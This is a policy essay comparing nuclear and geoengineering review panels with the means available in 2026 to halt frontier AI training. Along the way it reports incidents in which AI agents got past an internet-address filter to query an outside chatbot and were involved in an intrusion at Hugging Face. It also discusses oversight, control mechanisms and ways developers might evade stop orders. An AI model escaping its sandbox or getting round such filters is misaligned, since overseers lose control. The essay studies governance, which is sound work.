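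As at Tsuruga, the finding was not final. Hokuriku Electric had applied in 2014 to restart Unit 2, and in that review it submitted new evidence, including unbroken minerals that had grown across the faults long before the period in question. In March 2023 the NRA concluded that no active faults lay beneath the site.

The panel had warned of a danger that, on the later evidence, did not exist. A rule that requires certainty will hold back some harmless reactors, so this doesn't make the review a failure. If ten reactors each have one suspect fault, only one of the faults is active, and the evidence can clear six of the nine inactive ones, the rule stops four reactors, three of them needlessly. Better evidence should later release some of those three. If a regulator working under such a rule never reversed a finding, one might suspect that it was ignoring new evidence. The NRA looked again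 at both plants, and cleared one and refused the other. It seems neither to have defended its panels regardless of the evidence nor to have given way to any operator that persisted.

The wording of the Shika finding is harder to defend. The 2015 draft fairly described thin evidence, but the stronger 2016 version has not held up, and correcting it took seven years. At 80 per cent of full output, a reactor the size of Shika 2 (1,206 megawatts) would have generated about 59 terawatt-hours in that time. Gas-fired plants would emit roughly 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to produce the same electricity. These figures are upper limits on the finding's effect, since other parts of the safety review might have kept the reactor closed for much of the period anyway. A panel could shorten such delays by stating in its finding what evidence would reverse it.

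The utilities that were supposed to buy Japan Atomic Power's electricity paid for much of the shutdown at Tsuruga. The company has sold no electricity since 2011 and has depended on fixed payments from these utilities, which may help explain how it could afford to go on arguing for so long.

In January 2024 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto peninsula. The Shika plant suffered no major damage, though some water spilled from a spent fuel pool. Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the risk of an accident there was low because the plant was shut down. The delay may therefore have made the plant somewhat safer, but the earthquake doesn't vindicate the 2016 panel, which was concerned about the ground rupturing under the buildings, not about shaking from a fault elsewhere.

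### Harvard's promise not to fly

The Harvard professors Frank Keutsch and David Keith planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would release at most two kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main component of chalk, and measure how the particles spread and reflected sunlight. Few people thought this amount dangerous. Critics objected to the whole idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, known as solar geoengineering, and feared that an outdoor experiment would make it respectable.

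No US public body existed to weigh such a proposal, so Harvard created an advisory committee in 2019. Three outsiders chose the chair, California state official Louise Bedsworth, and she chose the other members. MIT Technology Review noted that they were all based in the United States and that, according to one observer, none was an outspoken critic of geoengineering. DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report* describes the committee's task as advising Harvard on "if and under what conditions SCoPEx could proceed".

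This mandate gave the committee no power to forbid anything, but the researchers promised more than it required. In 2019 they said they would wait for the review and would heed a determination to stop. Katharine Mach, a member of the committee, described a weaker commitment. She told the same magazine she understood that the team would treat the guidance with the "utmost seriousness" and "respond in a public way", which would have left the team free to go ahead after responding. When planning its first flight, the Keutsch Group made the promise more exact. It wrote that it would not proceed "without a formal recommendation authorizing the flight" from the committee to Harvard's management, so the flight would be off even if the committee never reached a decision.

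The flight was to take place in June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, because the team could not find a suitable American operator in time. It would test the balloon's steering, power and communications and release no particles. The team asked the committee to decide by 15 February. The committee still hadn't decided on 7 March, when the launch operator, Swedish Space Corporation, published *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021). The statement called the committee's approval "a basic prerequisite" but reserved the final decision for the operator, so the flight needed approval from both.

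Meanwhile the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, protested in an open letter quoted by Swedes in the States that a committee with this role had no member from Sweden. On 31 March the committee publicly advised Harvard to suspend any test flights in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on public engagement in Sweden that included Indigenous people. The committee had not found the flight unsafe. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight the same day, and Keutsch's team said it fully supported the committee's advice.

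### Whether the advice was binding

Harvard followed the advice, but that doesn't show it had to. The promise was a public statement, and the committee had no authority over the university. The team had also lost its launch operator by the end of that day, so ignoring the committee would still have left it without one. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Swedish Space Corporation suspended the flight under pressure from the Saami Council. The corporation itself cited its talks with experts, stakeholders and the committee, and Harvard's agreement.

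The promise probably still mattered. Breaking it would have embarrassed Harvard badly, which raises C in the override condition, and B was small because the team stood to lose only an early trial of its equipment. The promise would have faced a real test only if the team had disagreed with the committee and had a balloon ready to launch.

The public engagement never took place, and the balloon never flew. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. On 18 March 2024 the committee published its final report and dissolved, and Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. The reported reasons included media scrutiny and the difficulty of responding to the committee's calls for broad, formal engagement (Mezha.Media, 2024).

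The committee had therefore contributed to a cancellation it never recommended. According to UC Santa Cruz, co-chair Sikina Jinnah and some of her colleagues would have wanted more work on engagement before advising Harvard to proceed. The project was waiting on that work, but nobody was clearly responsible for it. Bedsworth recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the committee and the researchers struggled over which of them should lead it.

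### The terms that give a finding force

The Japanese findings were much easier to turn into decisions because there was a stated criterion. Once the NRA had judged the fault at Tsuruga, it didn't need to weigh the value of the electricity. Harvard's committee had no comparable measure of how much engagement was enough, and had to invent its framework as it went along. In its closing statement, the committee advised Harvard to identify "clear criteria and decision points" for any launch (*Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, forwarded to a mailing list by Lockley, 2024). A rule for AI might forbid a training run if assessors can't rule out that its agents could reach the live internet. A panel could investigate that without deciding whether the company should build the model at all.

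In both countries, the project could not go ahead until someone approved it. This rule protects the public while experts argue, but it also lets reviewers take as long as they like. The NRA took nine years to answer Japan Atomic Power's application, though the company caused part of the delay, and Harvard's committee never gave its final recommendation on the Swedish flight. A deadline would help, as long as missing it doesn't count as approval. Otherwise a sponsor could get approval by submitting its documents late.

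Someone must also be obliged to make a decision. The NRA had to rule on the application, so the company eventually received a refusal with reasons it could contest. The Harvard researchers were advised to wait, but were neither permitted nor refused. This may be worse for a sponsor than a clear refusal, from which it could at least learn what to change.

Reconsideration worked at Shika because the operator could bring new evidence to people other than the panel that had made the finding. Tsuruga shows that the regulator must also be able to compare the operator's summaries with the original records, and that it should require new evidence each time. Otherwise a company could reverse a finding by rewriting the data or by resubmitting the same case until a reviewer accepted it.

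A halt can also be too narrow to cover later uses of a project's equipment. Harvard expected to reuse the SCoPEx balloon platform for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering. The committee had advised that any flight of the platform should follow engagement with people near the launch site, but it no longer existed to check whether this happened. It had also recommended that Harvard set up a new governance process if it went ahead with solar geoengineering research.

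In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, Bedsworth and Talati (2024) argue that Harvard created the committee too late, after the researchers had spent years designing the experiment. A promise to obey a panel is most useful before the sponsor has settled on a plan, but that is also when the sponsor knows least about what it is giving up.

The main weakness of a prior promise is that the sponsor can withdraw it, or decline to make it next time, unless a contract gives an outsider the right to enforce it. After the Swedish flight was called off, one of the lead investigators said that if the team did this again, "we won't be open in the same way", which worried Bedsworth. Japan Atomic Power had no such choice, because it needed the NRA's permission whether or not it liked the panel.

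## Who could stop a frontier AI project on a panel's finding

Japan's nuclear regulator could keep Japan Atomic Power's reactor shut by refusing permission to restart it. In December 2026 an American AI developer could begin a training run without anyone's permission, so a panel that thought a run was unsafe would have had to convince someone with the power to intervene. Few people had that power, most of them could stop only a release, and none had to follow the advice of outside experts.

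### Committees inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest formal power to overrule the company's managers. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The commitment is less explicit about training runs.

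Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had met certain conditions, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever halted a release. The committee can consult outside experts but doesn't have to follow their advice, and the public might never find out if it rejected that advice.

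At Anthropic, the board can stop anything the company does, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors but can't stop a project itself. A trustee who accepted a panel's finding would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members, and a training run might well finish before then. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

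Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to these bodies. They also propose that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that the company publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. If these steps failed, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body, but this would achieve little unless that body could act on them.

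### Halts that the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026 without being ordered to. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment on its latest models for two weeks. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion only on 26 August, so the published findings can't have caused the pause. OpenAI may have heard some of the findings earlier, since the investigators had been working in its offices. It restarted its largest planned run two days after the reports came out, but no public evidence shows that it had been waiting for them.

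OpenAI's second pause came in September. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of internal tests.

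Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before that promise had delayed anything. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it lacked the safeguards a model required. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under a rewritten policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise with this condition will seldom require any company to pause.

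Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to allow time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and reports that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

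Amodei's explanation of the delay doesn't mention an outside finding either. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that Anthropic disclosed the decision on 26 October in the documents for its stock-market listing. METR published its report on the company's accelerating research ten days later. METR had been gathering evidence inside the company since August, so it may have influenced the decision privately, but nobody has said it did.

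The newsletter also objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can tell when the delay ends. It accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator with access to the schedule could check the original dates and when the delay ends. The benefit of the delay is harder to establish. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect.

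In each case the managers had themselves concluded that they should wait. The halts show that a developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but they are poor evidence that a panel could force one to stop.

### The European Union's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act gives independent experts a formal part in restricting a frontier model. Under the Act, the Commission chooses a Scientific Panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must state the panel's reasons.

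The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model, with panel members among the evaluators. It can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

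A qualified alert from the panel doesn't suspend anything, and the EU AI Act doesn't oblige the Commission to restrict a model in response. The Commission can leave the model on the market if it thinks the experts are wrong or fears a dispute with the US government. No restriction is publicly known to have followed such an alert.

The Act also excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to stop a training run in California, but it could make the resulting model harder to sell. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was internal, so the Commission could not have withdrawn it from the market.

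### What American states require

State laws mostly require developers to disclose and document. Under Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and must hire an auditor each year to check its compliance. A yearly audit may come months after a training run ends. An auditor's finding of a breach can support a penalty, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the auditor before starting the next run.

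California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and notify the state of serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The state's two laws of September 2026, one on standards for verification organisations and one on a registry, regulate evaluators rather than training runs.

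A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Developers would have made the first judgement about that risk, and the attorney general could have gone to court. The governor vetoed the bill.

### What Washington has used and what it has promised

In 2026 the federal government used an export control order to make Anthropic take frontier models offline for 18 or 19 days. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, which is not the reason a safety panel would give for withdrawing a model. Officials can apply these controls without an independent finding that a model is dangerous, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of their decisions from the ordinary rules on public notice and judicial review of agency action. Withdrawing a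 model also doesn't prevent its developer from training another.

This episode shows that a government can stop a frontier company quickly. It is still unclear whether a government can do so for a stated safety reason that someone outside government has checked.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 has not supplied a procedure for stopping a project on a panel's finding, because the government has not published the framework that was to accompany it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted the order to make testing compulsory. Compulsory testing would not necessarily let the government stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models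 before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. Developers would therefore have an incentive to give evaluators more than they could check in time. The institute concludes that the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor has no legal remedy if a company rejects its advice. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed initiatives of this kind but argued that the public would be endangered if even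 one company backed away from its voluntary commitments.

A court might also stop a project. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno.com, carries a headline about a lawsuit to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. To get a preliminary injunction from a US federal court, a plaintiff normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A finding that a developer had failed to show its plan was safe would not meet that test by itself. The court would also hear experts chosen by the two sides, unless it appointed some of its own.

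### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's proposals for a government power to stop AI models have grown broader and more specific. The Decoder reported that in June Amodei wanted an agency able to block or pull models that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they fly. In October Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the Commerce Department would in effect have been the only agency able to stop a model.

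The November essay proposes five elements for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
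4. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei also writes that the government should be able to block releases, internal deployments and frontier training that present an unacceptable risk. These powers would cover every stage at which a panel might object. Evaluators would provide evidence, but the government would decide. The passage doesn't require the government to follow the evaluators or to explain why it didn't. Amodei does want a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and that process could easily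 include a duty to answer the evaluators.

The waiting period is different because it needs no finding of danger. It is a scheduled hold point that a panel could use to examine a model before the model helps build its successor. The 11 weeks METR spent gathering data at Anthropic would fit within the proposed range. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. That is half of the 20 business days that several evaluators consider a common minimum, so it may delay the company's research more than it helps a reviewer.

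Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. He supports the waiting period but would make it longer, and he doubts the fifth principle. Any decision on whether safeguards have kept up with capability will be contested, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without judging whether a model is safe.

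That objection applies to expert review in general. A cap on computing power resembles Japan's rule on active faults, because the experts only have to measure something. It would be easier to enforce than a panel's opinion, but it would also restrict harmless research and allow a dangerous experiment that used little computing power. A panel could still advise on where to set the cap.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of the risk assessments but doubts that the first two principles would constrain companies. He expects that a company that wanted to could meet the formal requirements for a risk report without taking it seriously. One answer is to make the report a condition of starting the run, so that an evasive report would delay the run.

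Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm under existing law even when they comply with the rules. Liability increases L in the override condition because the company would pay for more of the damage. But the company couldn't pay the full cost of a catastrophe that exceeded what it is worth.

A bill may have better prospects from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

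### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress.

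OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)<sup>−1/n</sup>.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If the probability were one in five, the perplexity would be 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

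Perplexity is useful as a trigger for review because an outsider could check it by running the model on a text it had not seen in training, and developers can often predict it before a large pretraining run. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss the kind of training that led to the incidents of 2026, and the other evaluations would have to catch it. Different companies' figures are also comparable only if the companies use the same text and count words or word fragments in the same way.

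As NDTV Profit and Anews describe it, the statement leaves open who would judge developers' demonstrations. If each developer judges its own, the thresholds amount to another safety framework. Developers could instead agree to submit their demonstrations to one panel and wait for its verdict, which would give the panel contractual authority to stop a project.

### A contract that gives an outsider the stop

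Rosenbacke and colleagues have worked out some of the terms of such a contract. An independent supervisor inside each company could forbid a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and a pooled fund would pay the supervisor's team.

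A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a deadline for each step. In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a short stop, which only the independent body could extend. The company would have the right to a fast appeal. Every override and every limit on the supervisor's access would be published, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. The supervisor's decisions not to act would also be recorded and reviewed.

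The model for this is bank supervision. A bank supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw a licence. Most disputes end long before that because the bank knows the supervisor has these powers. An embedded evaluator who can only report lacks this leverage over a reluctant company. Bank supervision in the United States began without a statute, when the New York clearing house examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them.

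Bank supervisors have a mixed record. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite Credit Suisse. Its Swiss supervisor had raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but had not used the strongest ones by the time the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the same month, had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. In both cases the supervisors had noticed serious problems and had the legal power to do more. A body with the power to stop AI projects could fail in the same way, which is a good reason to record its decisions not to use that power.

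In Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, the independent body is five to seven people who would judge companies' published answers about who controls what. It would not evaluate models or certify safety. But it would also decide whether an emergency stop should continue, and that decision would often depend on technical evidence about a model. To fill this gap, the body would need its own experts or a standing arrangement to call a review panel within days.

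A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work elsewhere. As a safeguard, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. To avoid penalising the first company to sign, the stops would take effect only once an agreed number had joined. They accept that these measures will not restrain an unwilling company and that lasting oversight needs a law. Three of them disclose some interest in the idea, since they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

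### Licences and bans

Licensing would put the developer in Japan Atomic Power's position. In Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman suggested a federal agency to license AI above a certain capability level, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime that September. Belfield's scheme of advance approval for large training runs would eventually work much the same way.

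A licensing law could require a project to wait for the panel's report, require the authority to respond to the report, or forbid a licence without a favourable finding. The last option would give the panel a veto, and the run could not proceed until the panel issued a finding, so the law would need to fund the panel well enough to report promptly.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and strong public support. This makes expert agreement a condition of lifting the ban, but the statement doesn't appoint anyone to decide when experts agree. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg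 Casar that would ban superintelligent AI permanently. Under the bill, experts would mainly have to determine which projects the ban covered.

### Abuse of the power to stop

Many people who worry about AI companies also distrust the officials who would control them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. A government could use a safety law to punish a company that had criticised it, or to extract favours before a release.

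Leaving the law as it is doesn't remove this danger, because the export control order shows that the government can already take models offline without a public finding that they are unsafe. A statute that required an independent finding, published reasons and a quick appeal would make an arbitrary stop harder to defend. Lifland expects contested decisions and "many huge problems" with a government power to block, but he still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

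A law could bar officials from stopping a project without the panel's support, which would protect the company. It could instead require them to stop a project whenever the panel objects, which would protect the public from a government that favours the company. A law that did both would give the panel the whole decision, and the argument that elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable would count against it. Neither rule helps much if the government can dismiss the experts, as it did with most of the board reviewing Yucca Mountain.

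Le Pogam also complains that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic has written a draft bill, which lends this some support. Large developers can also afford review more easily. For example, a hypothetical $5 million review would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50 per cent to that of a $10 million run.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller projects, so the rule in practice applies to incumbents. This protects a start-up until it approaches the frontier, when it would face the full cost with less revenue than its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services and requirements that increase with capability, but admit that these would only reduce the disadvantage. They also think the companies under review must not write the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology says the government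 could assess the roughly five frontier developers itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

The table sets out who could act as of December 2026, followed by the main proposals.

| Body | Action it can stop | Trigger | Role of outside experts | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Training, internal use, release | Their own judgement | Advice they may reject | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic, with no outside finding known to be the cause |
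| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Release; power over training less explicit | Its own judgement | May be consulted | Unknown; its chair would not say |
| Anthropic's board | Training, internal use, release | Its own judgement | Advice it may reject | No halt publicly attributed to the board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly; it chooses directors | None set for a halt | May bring it concerns | No halt known |
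| European Commission | Availability in the EU | Breach of the AI Act or a systemic risk | Scientific Panel can send an alert; Commission decides | No restriction after an alert publicly known |
| Illinois and California | None directly under the disclosure and audit laws described | Breach of a legal duty can bring penalties | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois | Not applicable |
| US export control authorities | Supply of models to users | National security or foreign policy | None required | Yes, Anthropic models offline for 18 or 19 days |
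| White House accord | None enforceable | Voluntary commitment | External auditor | No halt known |
| US courts | Whatever an injunction covers | Legal claim, normally with likely irreparable harm | Witnesses | Lawsuit reported; no halt known |
| Government agency under Amodei's principles | Training, internal use, release | Unacceptable risk, or thresholds crossed without matching safeguards | Testing and embedded evaluation; government decides | Proposal |
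| Judge of OpenAI's thresholds, not yet named | Progress past a capability threshold | Safeguards not shown to be adequate | Not settled | Proposal |
| Supervisor under the stop contract | Listed training runs, releases and agent activities | Evidence standard set by the contract | Supervisor holds the stop | Proposal |
| Licensing authority | Training or release without a licence | Developer fails to meet the licence conditions | Advice or veto, depending on the law | Proposal |

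## Whether a halt would hold, and what wrong findings would cost

If one of these bodies accepts a panel's finding and forbids a training run, the ban makes people safer only if nobody soon carries out much the same run elsewhere and the panel was right to object.

### How a training run differs from a reactor

A halt is harder to verify for an AI training run than for a nuclear reactor. A reactor stays on one site, and Japan Atomic Power couldn't move Tsuruga 2 away from its geological fault. A reactor also takes years to build in plain view and needs a licence, so a regulator that refuses permission can be fairly sure nobody is running it in secret. A training run needs a large data centre, but the building usually exists already and does other work, and from outside it looks the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

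A developer could evade a stop order by renting chips in another country. If the order covered only runs above a certain size, it could split the work into smaller runs, each starting from the last one's checkpoint, or describe the run as fine-tuning of an existing model. It could also shift its effort to another stage of development. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to alternatives such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Even a developer that halts in good faith can continue much of the work. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed pretraining, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A stop order would therefore have to cover any work likely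 to produce a similar model, not just the run named in the plan.

Nuclear projects move too. After Albrecht refused the reprocessing plant at Gorleben, the industry began building one at Wackersdorf. The refusal still protected the people around Gorleben, because the plant would not be built near them. A misaligned model, however, can do damage over the internet, so halting its training in California does little for the people it threatens if the developer trains it in Norway instead, or if a competitor trains a similar one.

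A frontier training run is hard to hide. Three Berkeley professors, writing in Mint, point out that training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. An evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips that known projects declare, then using satellite images and electricity use to look for any missing chips.

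This advantage will shrink if algorithms keep improving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, and inspectors could easily miss those. This matters little for a halt of a few months. For a halt meant to last decades, they would also ban some AI research, though they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea.

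If the dangerous model already exists, forbidding further training isn't enough, because the developer can still use the model to do AI research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists restrictions on running models, as well as on training them, among the powers that authorities may need. Scher and colleagues expect restrictions on running models to require more invasive monitoring, which is one reason they give for stopping early.

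### If one developer stops and the others continue

The most common objection to a halt is that competitors would take over. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Anthropic took a similar view in June 2026. According to a Fudan University summary, it wanted any pause to be collective and verified, because a pause by one company would accomplish much less.

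How much halting one project reduces the overall risk depends on the kind of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each plan a run with a 2 per cent chance that agents escape and do serious damage. If the three chances are independent, the probability of at least one such accident is about 5.9 per cent. Stopping one run cuts it to about 4 per cent, even if the other two go ahead. But suppose the danger comes from the first model to reach some level of capability, whoever builds it. Then stopping the leader only changes who builds that model and when, and the risk may rise if the next company is more careless.

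The Hugging Face intrusion was an accident of the first kind, while fears about which country builds a superintelligent system first are of the second. People often use the competition objection against halts meant to prevent either kind, but it is much stronger against those meant to prevent the second.

A halt gains some time even if a rival will eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months but expects catching up to take about a year. Chinese developers learn a lot by training on the output of American models and using American algorithms, so they would progress more slowly if the Americans stopped. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six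 Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. These figures are for a halt across the whole American industry, and a company that stopped alone could lose its lead to another American company much sooner.

The end of a halt can be dangerous too. If developers accumulate chips during the halt, they may start training on all of them at once when it ends. AI Futures Project fears that progress would then be very fast. Under its simplest proposal for a pause, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep earning money and couldn't train frontier models, but they might stockpile training data to use after the pause.

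### Agreements to stop together

The stop contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed. That number is hard to choose. If every developer must sign, a single refusal could block the contract. Tech Trenches made this complaint about Anthropic's June proposal, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." With only two or three signatories, developers that hadn't signed could overtake them during a halt.

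The number of companies that must sign the contract could depend on how long halts are likely to last. For a three-month halt, the contract must include the companies that could overtake a stopped rival in that time, but not one that is a year behind. A contract for short suspensions could therefore start with fewer signatories than one for an indefinite pause.

A company that signs can still leave later. AI Futures Project calls such voluntary arrangements very fragile, because a single defection could restart the race. The Berkeley professors are more hopeful about agreements between countries. A country that cheats gains once, then loses the benefits of cooperation. That loss gives it a reason to keep its word only if it expects its dealings with the other countries to continue. A government that thought one victory in AI would be permanent would have much less to fear from later retaliation,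 so others would need to detect its cheating before it won.

*AI Breakout Time* uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for an enforceable pause. The deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond to a breach. The post attributes the deal's collapse to political pressures largely unrelated to this mechanism. That may be a fair defence of the design, but an AI halt would face political pressures too.

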